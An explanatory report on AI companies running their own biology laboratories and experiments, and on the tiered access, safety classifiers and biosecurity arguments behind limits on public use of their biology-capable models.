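# AI Companies' Own Biology Laboratories and the Limits They Set on Public Use of Their Models

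## What the arrangement is and who can use which models

Some AI companies have begun to do their own biology research while limiting how much biology the public can do with their models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs a laboratory for physical experiments and uses automated blocks to limit the biology requests ordinary customers can make of its strongest public model. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, offers GPT-Rosalind, its model for life sciences research, only to organizations that pass a review. Both companies say they want to speed up medicine but worry that their models could also help someone make a biological weapon.

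Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September 2026 that a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, was open to all customers. Anthropic's release announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, said that questions about life sciences research and development would still go to the company's less capable Opus models. Two weeks later, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, confirmed to Reuters that the company had a biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. He compared the setup to that of most biotech companies, with some work done in-house and some at outside partners, according to the Reuters story carried by Geo News, *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug programme* (2026). Anthropic opened an approval program for outside biologists the same week, according to Сизов's *Anthropic вже керує лабораторією, що проводить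 біологічні експерименти* (2026), a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's coverage.

News that week reported that Anthropic was running experiments, that outsiders could now apply to use its strongest biology model, and that professional questions from biologists without approval would still go to a weaker one. SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026), a report from an industry conference earlier in the year, had already reported in its headline that the company was building laboratories.

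### The basic terms

A wet laboratory is a place for physical experiments on cells, proteins, chemicals and other samples. Such experiments are needed, for example, to test protein binders, which are small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many medicines do. A model can design a binder on a computer, but somebody then has to make the protein, mix it with the target and measure whether the two stick. That step still takes weeks, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. When Anthropic had a Claude model design binders for 12 targets and sent the designs to two outside organizations, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15 percent in the field. About half still failed, and only the physical test could show which ones.

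Dual-use research has methods or results that could serve medicine or cause serious harm. For example, laboratories study how influenza viruses change from year to year so that vaccine makers can pick the right strains, but the same knowledge could in principle interest someone who wanted a virus to evade the vaccine. AI companies often can't tell from the wording of a question which of these people is asking, and many of the measures described in this report exist because of that problem.

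Uplift is the ability a person gains from a model beyond what other available tools and sources give. A model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who has the textbook. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 trial, limited to basic laboratory protocols, in which some participants had Claude and the others had only the internet. Anthropic saw no uplift, but the trial had only eight participants, all of whom did surprisingly well, so it could hardly have settled whether Claude gives any.

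A safety classifier is a smaller automated system that checks requests and answers and blocks those in a prohibited category. If it blocks a harmless request, such as a pupil's question about photosynthesis, the error is called a false positive.

Fallback means sending a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Suppose a chemist at a detergent company asks Claude Fable to plan the purification of a stain-removing enzyme. If the classifier flags this as professional biology, a weaker Claude Opus model answers instead. Anthropic introduced this design to the public with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In the launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic conceded that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and said they trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. That average covers all customers, including the many who never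 ask about biology, so a working biologist can learn little from it about how often their own sessions will trigger the safeguards.

### One Claude model with two names, and a separate model at OpenAI

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model, which Anthropic offers with two levels of safeguards. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, which is why Anthropic is willing to offer it to everyone. Mythos is no more intelligent, but it has looser safeguards in those areas, and organizations have to apply to use it. Anthropic released the current versions in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, where a token is a small chunk of text.

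Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, gives one example of what users gain from the permission. It lists a score of 85.1 percent for Mythos 5.2 on designing new protein binders and no score for Fable 5.2, because Fable's safeguards intervene on that kind of task. When the safeguards intervened on biology tasks in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 finished the work, so a biology score listed for Fable can partly measure Opus.

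Biologists approved for Anthropic's program get looser life sciences safeguards, but the other safeguards stay in place. Cybersecurity has a separate program. Mythos started in security, when the company gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in June.

GPT-Rosalind differs from OpenAI's public models in its specialization as well as in who may use it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presented it in April as a model built for biology, drug discovery and translational medicine, which is the work of turning laboratory findings into treatments. How much the specialization added at first is debatable. The first version beat the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on only 6 of 11 tasks on LABBench2, which tests research skills such as finding literature and designing protocols.

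This difference matters for measuring the access gap, which is how much the biology help available inside a company differs from what the public can get. Comparing Fable with Mythos isolates the effect of the safeguards because the model is the same. A better answer from GPT-Rosalind, however, might come from the specialized model, looser safeguards, or both.

### Four levels of access

The public can use general-access models, which are available to any customer with the company's standard safeguards. Anthropic's strongest general-access model is Fable 5.2. OpenAI's general-access models do not include GPT-Rosalind, its specialized model, but anyone can add a free plugin that connects these models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. The plugin is useful for looking things up but does not give access to GPT-Rosalind.

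A trusted-access program gives vetted people or organizations wider use of a model than the public has. Anthropic's is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers Mythos with safeguards suited to professional research and development. OpenAI has two tiers. Its help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the lower tier, Rosalind Discovery, as intended for everyday scientific work: reviewing literature, analyzing data, interpreting protocols, and planning experiments. Discovery customers use the older Rosalind 5.5 model, and OpenAI monitors them more strictly than it does upper-tier customers.

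At OpenAI, the approved users with the fewest safeguards are customers of Rosalind Research, the upper tier, which the company reserves for frontier biological work. OpenAI requires a further review even for organizations that already have Discovery. The tier includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, and OpenAI still applies biological safeguards to it. In trials Anthropic described in 2025, participants drafted plans for acquiring a hypothetical bioweapon, and some of them used a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic argued that trusted parties sometimes need such a version because nobody can otherwise measure the most the model can do.

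Company staff can use models that no customer has. On 17 September, Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) described work with "an internal, general-purpose research model". In just under four weeks, the model rewrote more than 30 open-source programs that scientists use to predict and design biological molecules, making them run roughly four times faster on average. Because this was programming for biology, it is only indirect evidence of how freely staff can ask biological questions. The binder designs are more direct evidence, since Anthropic's own team ran that project with Mythos 5.1 without having to apply for the approval a customer would need.

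A company does not always control these access levels alone. Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time after its June launch, and Anthropic restored access for a set of US organizations only after the US government approved. In September, Mythos 5.1 was still open only to US organizations, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to widen access in the US and abroad.

### Two meanings of "restricted"

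A "restricted" model can be one that few people may use or one that is limited in what it will do. Anyone can use Fable, but it is limited in the biology it will do. Most people can't use Mythos, GPT-Rosalind or the companies' internal models, but those with access can do more biology than the public can. A headline about a "restricted biology model" could refer to either kind, although the two have nearly opposite consequences for a scientist using them.

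From here on, "restricted model" means a model, or a version of one with fewer safeguards, that only company staff or approved outsiders can use. Fable is a general-access model, no matter how many biology questions its classifiers block.

### How the arrangement developed

The public safeguards began much narrower than they are now. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported in May 2025 that the company was releasing Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a weapon. He also said it was not trying to block every misuse, only to "really narrowly target the most pernicious." In September 2025 Anthropic still described its classifiers as blocking a narrow class of information. A year later Fable was passing all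 life sciences research and development requests to a weaker model.

That is a large change in scope, but the effect on customers is smaller than it sounds because they usually still get an answer from Opus. Anthropic also reports that harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine trigger Fable 5.1's biology safeguards 85 percent less often than they triggered the safeguards launched with Fable 5.

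| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against weapons misuse, as Perrigo reported. |
| 16 April 2026 | OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind for qualified business customers in the United States. |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public, with fallback to Claude Opus 4.8, and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of security organizations. |
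| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with the first few participants already in its program for biologists. |
| 11 September 2026 | OpenAI takes GPT-Rosalind out of its preview phase and offers it to eligible organizations worldwide. |
| 15–18 September 2026 | Anthropic confirms its wet laboratory to Reuters, whose story Geo News carried, and opens the Life Sciences Verification Program to applicants. |
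| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. |
| December 2026 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the current Claude pair. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Rosalind Research to a limited set of Research customers and Rosalind 5.5 to Discovery customers. |

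## Why AI companies run physical biology experiments

A computer can check a mathematical proof. According to Anthropic, Claude recently wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in Lean, a programming language whose software verifies every step. Programmers can check code almost as easily by running it on test cases. Because these checks are fast and cheap, a model can fail many times in an afternoon and keep only the attempt that works.

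AI companies test designed proteins in the laboratory because software predictions of how a protein will fold and whether it will bind its target are often wrong. Cells may make too little of the protein, or it may misfold or clump together before it reaches the target. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude picked 1,320 designs for 15 targets after several rounds of computer screening, and 354 of them bound.

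OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), its account of an experiment with the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks, starts from the same problem. In the full paper on that experiment, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe two bottlenecks in science, hands-on laboratory work and the intelligence needed to plan and interpret experiments. Better models ease only the second, and they also add to the ideas waiting to be tested.

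### From a design to a measurement

Biologists often describe their work as a cycle of design, build, test and learn. Developing a protein binder is a good example because a model can do nearly all of the design step.

A scientist gives the model a target protein and a goal. The model chooses a spot on the target's surface and runs specialist programs that propose shapes for a binder, a protein that attaches to that spot. Other programs suggest chains of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, that should fold into those shapes. The model then uses prediction software to discard designs that look unlikely to bind or to stay dissolved. The final output is a list of text strings, with one letter for each amino acid.

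To build the designs, a laboratory orders DNA encoding each one and puts it into cells, or into a mixture of machinery taken from cells, which uses the DNA to make the protein. Some designs fail at this stage because they yield no usable protein.

The laboratory measures how tightly each surviving protein binds to the target. The usual measure is the dissociation constant, roughly the concentration of binder at which half of the target molecules have one attached. A lower constant means tighter binding. Anthropic counts a binder as high-affinity if its constant is below 10 nanomolar, a very small concentration.

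The learning step starts when the laboratory reports which designs produced protein, which ones bound and how tightly, and how the control samples behaved. The model can look for patterns in these measurements and propose another batch of designs. Failures are also useful because they rule out ideas that looked good on the computer.

BigHat Biosciences, a drug developer with an automated laboratory, used this process with Claude on about 1,010 variants of its drug candidates over about ten weeks. Partway through, Claude and the researchers reanalyzed the raw data and changed both the experimental protocol and the measures for judging candidates, according to 龙 in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药*, a Chinese account of Anthropic's drug work. A model that only produced one list of designs at the start could not have made that correction. The best variant bound more than ten times as tightly as the starting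 molecule.

Adaptyv Bio, which tests protein designs for customers, expects the whole cycle to become automatic, with a general model planning the campaign, specialist programs designing the molecules, and an automated laboratory measuring them. Adaptyv sells the laboratory part, so it has an interest in this forecast, but the Ginkgo experiment described below already worked much this way.

### Anthropic's laboratory

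An AI company can have its designs tested without owning a laboratory. For example, Adaptyv and Twist Bioscience made and tested the designs in Anthropic's 15-target campaign. The need for physical tests therefore explains why AI companies pay for experiments, but Anthropic must have had a further reason to build its own laboratory.

Eric Kauderer-Abrams of Anthropic gave Reuters two reasons for the company to run its own biology experiments, speed and firsthand experience in biology. He said in the interview, which Geo News carried, that some tasks go "much faster in our own hands." Anthropic still sends work to outside laboratories when that is more efficient. Kauderer-Abrams also said that life sciences was already one of the company's biggest areas of investment by headcount and resources.

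An Anthropic spokesperson then told Reuters that the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery, and declined to elaborate. Five days later, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) explained its purpose. Anthropic had formed a research group in the spring to see whether general AI models could speed up discoveries in fundamental biology. The group searches DNA data for undescribed protein families, forms hypotheses about them, and tests the hypotheses in the laboratory. Anthropic wanted AI agents to work with scientists at every step, and said this required its own laboratory and a single team responsible for everything from training Claude in biology to running the experiments.

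Other evidence fits this account. SynBioBeta had already described the laboratories in May as places for basic research. In a job advertisement titled *Research Associate, Biology*, Anthropic sought early-career bench scientists in San Francisco for a group focused on "fundamental biological discoveries."

The laboratory's first announced result was also basic science. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reported that researchers had about 950 Claude agents search a huge DNA database. The agents found that some viruses that infect bacteria carry genes for a group of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The genes are next to repeated DNA sequences that resemble CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for gene editing. Anthropic does not yet know what the enzymes do.

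Who found the enzymes first is also disputed. A biologist in Copenhagen said his team had been studying them for four years, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). If he is right, the agents rediscovered enzymes that specialists already knew about. That would still be an achievement for a mostly automated search, but a smaller one than the word "novel" suggests.

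The second result depended more on physical work. In November, Anthropic's *Investigating vault particles with Claude* (2026) presented the first three-dimensional structure of a vault particle from prokaryotes, the group of organisms that includes bacteria. Vaults are large, hollow particles known from animal cells. The team had to isolate the particle and map its structure, which could not be done by searching DNA data.

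Accounts differ on whether people or robots do the lab work. Two people familiar with the laboratory told Reuters that Anthropic was embracing physical automation, and one said the company wanted Claude to direct robots through experiments with limited human intervention. But according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic wrote in its September post that "all of the lab work is performed by human scientists." Both accounts can be true if the robots are still mostly a plan. Kauderer-Abrams told Reuters that the use of AI to automate laboratory work was "in the very early innings," and the spokesperson said that human oversight and involvement were essential for safety.

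Anthropic already has some of the software such a plan would need. In August it described the Model Hardware Standard, a protocol that lets Claude control laboratory equipment. Scientists usually write scripts by hand to control when each instrument runs. With the protocol, Claude can write those scripts and notice and fix errors during an experiment. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of biology research, helped develop the protocol. Deutscher (2026) inferred in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* that the new laboratory would probably use it.

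### Anthropic's drug programs and partnerships

Anthropic announced in June that it would also develop drugs. The Decoder reported that the company would look for treatments for diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable. It planned to focus on preclinical work, before drugs are tested in people. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) reports that by late October the company had started programs for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy, a group of muscle-weakening diseases, and had formed research partnerships with six organizations.

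Anthropic acquired its muscular dystrophy work by buying Mithril Medicine, a biotech company that founder Cody Tranbarger had been running alone. Tranbarger had used Claude to coordinate contracts, shipping and experiments with 11 outside laboratories. In under 18 months, he reportedly took one candidate treatment from an idea to tests in mice, with encouraging early results. If the candidates keep doing well, Anthropic expects to be ready for human trials in late 2028 at the earliest. Most drugs fail in human trials, so even a candidate with good early results in mice may never become a treatment.

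This history helps explain the spokesperson's statement. Anthropic runs drug programs, but contract laboratories tested at least one of its candidates in mice, and the discoveries it has announced so far from its own laboratory are in basic biology. Outsiders can therefore infer little about the progress of Anthropic's drugs from the fact that it has a laboratory, or about its laboratory from the progress of its drugs.

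The six partnerships cover a wide range of work, and only some of it is done in a laboratory. The table lists the results 龙 reported from Anthropic's October post.

| Partner | What Claude was used for | Reported result | Did the result need a physical test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate Biomedicines | Redesigning part of the genetic instructions for a CAR-T therapy, which turns immune cells against cancer | One design was about 70 percent shorter than the standard version, and cells made about ten times as many of the receptors that recognize tumors | Yes |
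| Divergence Labs | Producing about 35,000 antibody designs for a food allergy drug in about a month | Twenty designs stripped IgE, the antibody behind many allergies, from immune cells, and three of those did better than the current standard drug | Yes |
| BigHat Biosciences | Improving existing drug candidates | Besides the tighter binding, one candidate stayed stable at temperatures 18°C higher | Yes |
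| Enveda | Checking manufacturing documents and drafting regulatory ones | Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found in 1,061 pages, plus 7 they had missed | No |
| The Column Group | Judging which drug targets are worth pursuing | A first tool has assessed 45 pairings of a target and a disease | No |
| Bristol Myers Squibb | Analyzing plans for early clinical trials | One prompt produced a first analysis that would normally take people days | No |

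Anthropic and its partners chose which results to publish, and the strength of the evidence varies. Enveda's test has the clearest comparison because human reviewers had checked the same documents. The human time needed for review fell from more than 25 hours to less than 3, which is the 89 percent drop in the headline of Udinmwen (2026), *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*. Claude's contribution at BigHat is harder to judge because the company improves molecules for a living, and its scientists would presumably have made some progress in ten weeks without Claude.

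Paperwork also slows drug development, and a faster laboratory would not reduce it. Anthropic has acknowledged that many delays come from policy and operations rather than gaps in scientific ability. Enveda's manufacturing chemists, for example, had been spending up to 75 percent of their time on documents. Claude drafted one regulatory document for the company in four hours instead of the usual three months or so.

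### OpenAI's experiment at an outside laboratory

OpenAI ran its experiment with GPT-5 in another company's laboratory. It connected the model to what Ginkgo calls its cloud laboratory in Boston, where customers send instructions through software and robots carry them out, and asked the model to make a protein more cheaply.

The method they chose, cell-free protein synthesis, makes proteins without growing living cells. Scientists break cells open, keep the protein-making machinery, and add DNA along with salts, energy sources and other chemicals. The machinery then makes the protein the DNA encodes. Scientists already use this method to make batches of new proteins quickly, so a cheaper recipe would also lower the cost of the build step in other projects. But the ingredients affect one another, so the best mixture is hard to find by intuition.

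GPT-5 designed experiments for plates with 384 tiny wells. Each plate held four copies of each of 78 mixtures, plus control samples. Before the robots started, software rejected any plan that the equipment could not carry out. The test protein glows green, so instruments could estimate how much of it each well contained by measuring the brightness. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notebook entries, and designed the next round. Smith and colleagues number the six rounds from 0 to 5.

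| Round | Plates | Different mixtures | What changed |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no example recipes or earlier results to work from. Copies of the same mixture gave very different readings, so staff changed some of the stock solutions. |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | GPT-5 used the first results. Costs fell, but yields stayed about the same. |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Staff had begun buying extra ingredients that GPT-5 suggested. Costs fell and yields rose. |
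| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | GPT-5 gained internet access, data analysis tools and a paper on the best previous recipe. Staff also improved the DNA and the cell extract. Performance jumped. |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Costs fell further and yields rose again. |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | The team changed how it scored the designs. Yields jumped at similar cost. |

The work took six months. Smith and colleagues count 480 plates, which matches the table's total, and 29,527 different mixtures. OpenAI gives 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures. The discrepancy makes the scale of the experiment uncertain but doesn't affect the cost comparison.

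The cheapest mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, 40 percent less than the best previous recipe's $698. Each liter cost about 23 percent less (about $1,283, down from $1,676) and yielded 27 percent more protein (3.04 grams, up from about 2.4). Part of the saving came from using less DNA and cell extract, which together accounted for more than 90 percent of the earlier recipe's cost.

These figures come from tests done by hand in small tubes, the same kind of container used for the earlier record. In the robots' plates, where less oxygen reaches the mixture, the cheapest recipe yielded only 0.29 grams per liter. Another recipe, which cost slightly more in tubes ($430 per gram), averaged 0.72 grams per liter in plates, though its results varied a lot. A laboratory that relies on robots might well prefer this recipe.

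It is unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. The big jump in round 3 followed several changes at once, including better DNA and cell extract from Ginkgo's staff and access to the paper describing the previous record. The comparison with the previous record also uses that paper's published figures, so differences between the two laboratories could account for some of the gain. But GPT-5 had suggested several ingredients that were critical to the earlier record before it had access to the paper, which is good evidence that it contributed useful chemistry of its own.

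According to Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, thinks the system succeeded mostly because it ran experiments around the clock and shared data across about a hundred hypotheses at once, not because it was smarter than scientists. Kelly's company sells this kind of laboratory time, but his explanation fits the scale of the work, since few human teams would test thousands of mixtures by hand before deciding what to try next.

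The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* called the experiment's limitations significant. The team tested one protein in one cell-free system, so the recipe may not work as well for other proteins or systems. GPT-5 chose what to mix and interpreted the results, but it depended on experienced staff to prepare the chemicals, load and unload the machines, and improve the protocols.

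OpenAI's approach suits a task that repeats the same steps thousands of times. It got access to expensive robots without building a laboratory, and paid mainly for experiments. Anthropic's basic research is probably harder to outsource. When scientists try to isolate a particle that nobody has isolated before, one result may change the next procedure, so it helps if the people planning the work are in the same building as the people doing it.

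It is less clear whether other AI developers run their own laboratories. Google DeepMind works on medicine partly through its sister company Isomorphic Labs, but that doesn't establish whether either company runs one. A closer comparison is Xaira Therapeutics, a drug company built around AI whose laboratory work produces training data as a main product. Xaira switches off single genes in cells or treats cells with chemicals, then measures the effects and uses the data to train models. Its chief executive, Marc Tessier-Lavigne, said at the conference SynBioBeta covered that the aim is a model that captures cause and effect in biology.

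### What the companies stand to gain

**Checking results** is the reason both companies give most directly. Kauderer-Abrams told Reuters that the final test in biology "is still and will be for a while in real lab work." This is a good reason to run experiments, but the companies could hire outside laboratories to run them. Outsiders may find those laboratories' results more convincing, since the laboratories have less at stake in whether Claude's designs succeed.

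Speed is a better reason for Anthropic to have its own laboratory. A team that sends samples to a contractor must wait for shipping and for a place in the contractor's queue, and these delays recur with every round of experiments. Anthropic has not published how long the same experiment takes in its own laboratory and at a contractor, so the time saved is unknown.

**Experience** is another stated reason. Anthropic says the best way to find the bottlenecks in drug development is to "get deeply involved in real drug programs," a line TechRadar used in publishing Udinmwen's article. The company said at its June event that this would also help it build better models and tools for the industry. People who have only read published papers may not realize how often an experiment fails because of a bad stock solution, as happened in the first round at Ginkgo. Staff who deal with such problems every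 week are more likely to notice when Claude's advice would not work in practice.

The need for training data may be the most important reason that Anthropic has only partly stated. Models improve at mathematics and programming by training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Biology has fewer such problems. Kauderer-Abrams said at the May conference that there is often "no single unambiguous source of truth" to train a model on. A laboratory can supply some of the missing answers by measuring the results of experiments.

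Anthropic put model training and laboratory work in a single team, which fits this explanation well. Its science group also says that it builds training environments and evaluations to improve Claude's scientific work, and results from the company's own laboratory probably inform at least some of this work. But the claim that Anthropic built the laboratory to collect training data is an inference, and the company has not said how much laboratory data it trains on.

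There is clearer evidence that AI companies entered biology for revenue than that they built laboratories for it. In October 2025 Kauderer-Abrams said Anthropic wanted "a meaningful percentage" of the world's life science work to run on Claude, according to Space Daily. Pharmaceutical Technology reported that Bristol Myers Squibb agreed in May 2026 to give Claude to more than 30,000 employees, and that OpenAI has made agreements with Novo Nordisk, Eli Lilly, Moderna and Sanofi. Bristol Myers Squibb later became one of Anthropic's six research partners, so a customer's problems can now directly shape Anthropic's research.

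Income from drugs is more speculative. Anthropic reportedly paid about $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, a startup with expertise in running drug programs, so it presumably expects some return. Anthropic says it isn't competing with drug and biotech companies, but customers may still worry about a supplier that has its own drug programs. Deutscher suggested that Anthropic might license discoveries to such companies and let them bring the drugs to market.

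**Mission** is the reason Anthropic's leaders emphasize most. Kauderer-Abrams told Reuters that the company exists to develop powerful AI in a way that benefits the world, and that life sciences offered the biggest opportunity to do so. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Fortune described this idea in February, when Anthropic announced partnerships with two large research institutes. Amodei also has a personal reason, since his father died of a disease only a few years before a cure arrived.

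The choice of rare childhood diseases supports this account, since a company interested only in profit would probably pick a larger market. A successful treatment would help patients, but it would also strengthen Anthropic's case for building more powerful AI. One of Reuters' anonymous sources said the company wanted to make progress on neglected diseases before its staff and the public lost faith that AI's benefits justified its harms, including lost jobs and possibly lost lives.

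Laboratory work could plausibly also help measure how dangerous models are, though neither company has presented this as the main purpose of its projects. A model may describe an experiment convincingly and still fail to get it to work, so physical tests can reveal abilities that written exams miss. After the Ginkgo experiment, OpenAI said that the ability to improve laboratory protocols might have implications for biosecurity, and that it would assess these under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks.

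Anthropic's laboratory could provide similar evidence, but only from harmless experiments. The company says the laboratory works only at the two lowest of the four standard biosafety levels and does not handle pathogens that can infect humans. Its scientists can test whether Claude helps them purify an unfamiliar protein, for example, but they would have to estimate from such results how much the model could help someone working with a dangerous virus.

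## The biosecurity case for limiting public access

No company can safely test whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon, because a realistic test would mean making one. The case for limiting public access is instead an argument with five premises, which researchers can examine separately:

1. Some governments, groups or individuals want biological weapons.
2. A lack of expertise is one of the things that stops them.
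3. AI models can supply some of that expertise.
4. A company often can't tell from a request whether the person asking means harm.
5. The worst outcome, the deliberate release of a disease that spreads, would be a catastrophe.

If all five are true, a company has to withhold some useful biology from everyone or find out who is asking, because refusing people who openly ask for a weapon won't solve the problem.

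The argument for limiting access can hold even if an attack is unlikely. In 2025 Anthropic placed the danger among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios" and acknowledged that its staff disagreed about how large the danger was. If, for illustration, unlimited access added a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of an attack that killed a million people, the average loss would be 100 lives a year, which could justify a good deal of inconvenience for biologists. At 1 in 10 million, the average loss would be a tenth of a life a year, and delays to medical research would probably do more harm. Nobody can estimate the true chance that precisely, so most researchers have studied the narrower question of how much models help people do biology.

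### Who might want the help

Governments are the best-documented candidates for seeking biological weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. But these states employ their own scientists, so restricting a public chatbot is unlikely to stop them.

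There is less evidence about small groups. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, tried and failed to make biological weapons in the early 1990s, then attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. The case supports two of the premises, since the cult wanted such weapons and apparently lacked the skill to make them. But one cult from thirty years ago is a poor guide to how many such groups exist now.

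A model would help some of these people more than others. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), someone working alone mainly gains information and troubleshooting help, and still has to do the physical work. An organized group can do more with the same information because it can pool skills and equipment. Insiders at a legitimate laboratory can get past checks on identity and authorization, so limits on a model do less to stop them. A state program gains less relative to what it already has, but even a modest improvement could matter more in a program with specialists, private data and advanced equipment.

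The limits that make sense for novices differ from those that make sense for experts. A novice needs help to reproduce something that experts already know how to make, so a company can block a narrow body of information about known weapons and hardly affect ordinary biologists. An expert already has much of that information and would benefit from the same help as any other scientist, such as planning experiments and analyzing data. To withhold that help, a company has to block a large part of professional biology or vet its users.

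Anthropic's limits have followed this logic. According to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, so the company aimed their safeguards mostly at novices. It can't give that assurance about its current models, which is its main reason for blocking far more biology on Fable than on Claude Opus 4.

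### Why harmful and useful requests look alike

Anthropic gives two medical examples of the problem. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier given only the early requests from either project would detect requests for help with a pathogen or a poison.

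A person who means harm can describe the work as ordinary research. Anthropic argues that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated, since a careful one would hide their intent. The user may not even know the work's purpose. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat program employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

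This premise is probably the strongest of the five, but it supports vetting users better than blocking requests. If the wording of a request doesn't reveal its purpose, reading it more strictly won't help much, but information about the person's employer, project and past use might.

### The thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards

Both companies have published capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic's are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks. One covers known chemical and biological weapons, and a model reaches it if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education. Another covers novel weapons.

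According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, Anthropic commits to at least its AI Safety Level 3 protections at these thresholds, whatever its competitors do. The protections include classifiers, access controls, and security measures. Anthropic first applied them to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having shown that the model was dangerous.

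Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it released Fable 5. It said the change would "better track the threat model of concern." The old wording described help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams," according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of companies' terms and policies. To meet the new threshold, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

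Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold looks higher. A model that considerably speeds up a competent team but cannot replace a top specialist at every stage could have met the old description and would not meet the new one. The change did not loosen public access, since Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. This suggests that the company's decisions about public access depend on more than the written threshold. Another version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July.

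The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help people with a basic technical background create known biological or chemical threats. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it could make a dangerous agent from start to finish without human involvement. GPT-5's experiment at Ginkgo was far from meeting the second condition for Critical, since it involved a harmless protein and people still prepared the chemicals and loaded the machines. But better laboratory automation could bring a model closer to Critical even if the model itself didn't improve.

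OpenAI has put many models in the High category, including ChatGPT agent and then the reasoning version of GPT-5 in 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna this August. OpenAI says GPT-Rosalind 5.5, the specialized model now offered to Discovery customers, met the threshold for High but not Critical. It also did better than the ordinary GPT-5.5 on beneficial biology tasks.

GPT-Rosalind is therefore in the same category as models that OpenAI offers to the general public, so the category alone can't explain why customers need approval to use GPT-Rosalind but not the others. OpenAI must also be weighing differences within the High category, or the effect of the looser safeguards that approved scientists need.

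### Exams and written plans

An exam is the cheapest way to measure a model's biological ability. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that come up in laboratory work. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of virology experts on questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Claude's score rose from below expert level to comfortably above it within a year.

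Newer models do better still. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an assessment by SecureBio, the nonprofit that designed the virology test. OpenAI switched off its biological content filters so that SecureBio could measure the model's own abilities, and GPT-5.6 Sol set records on several of the benchmarks. The result is weak evidence of what the public can get from the model, because the public version has the filters on.

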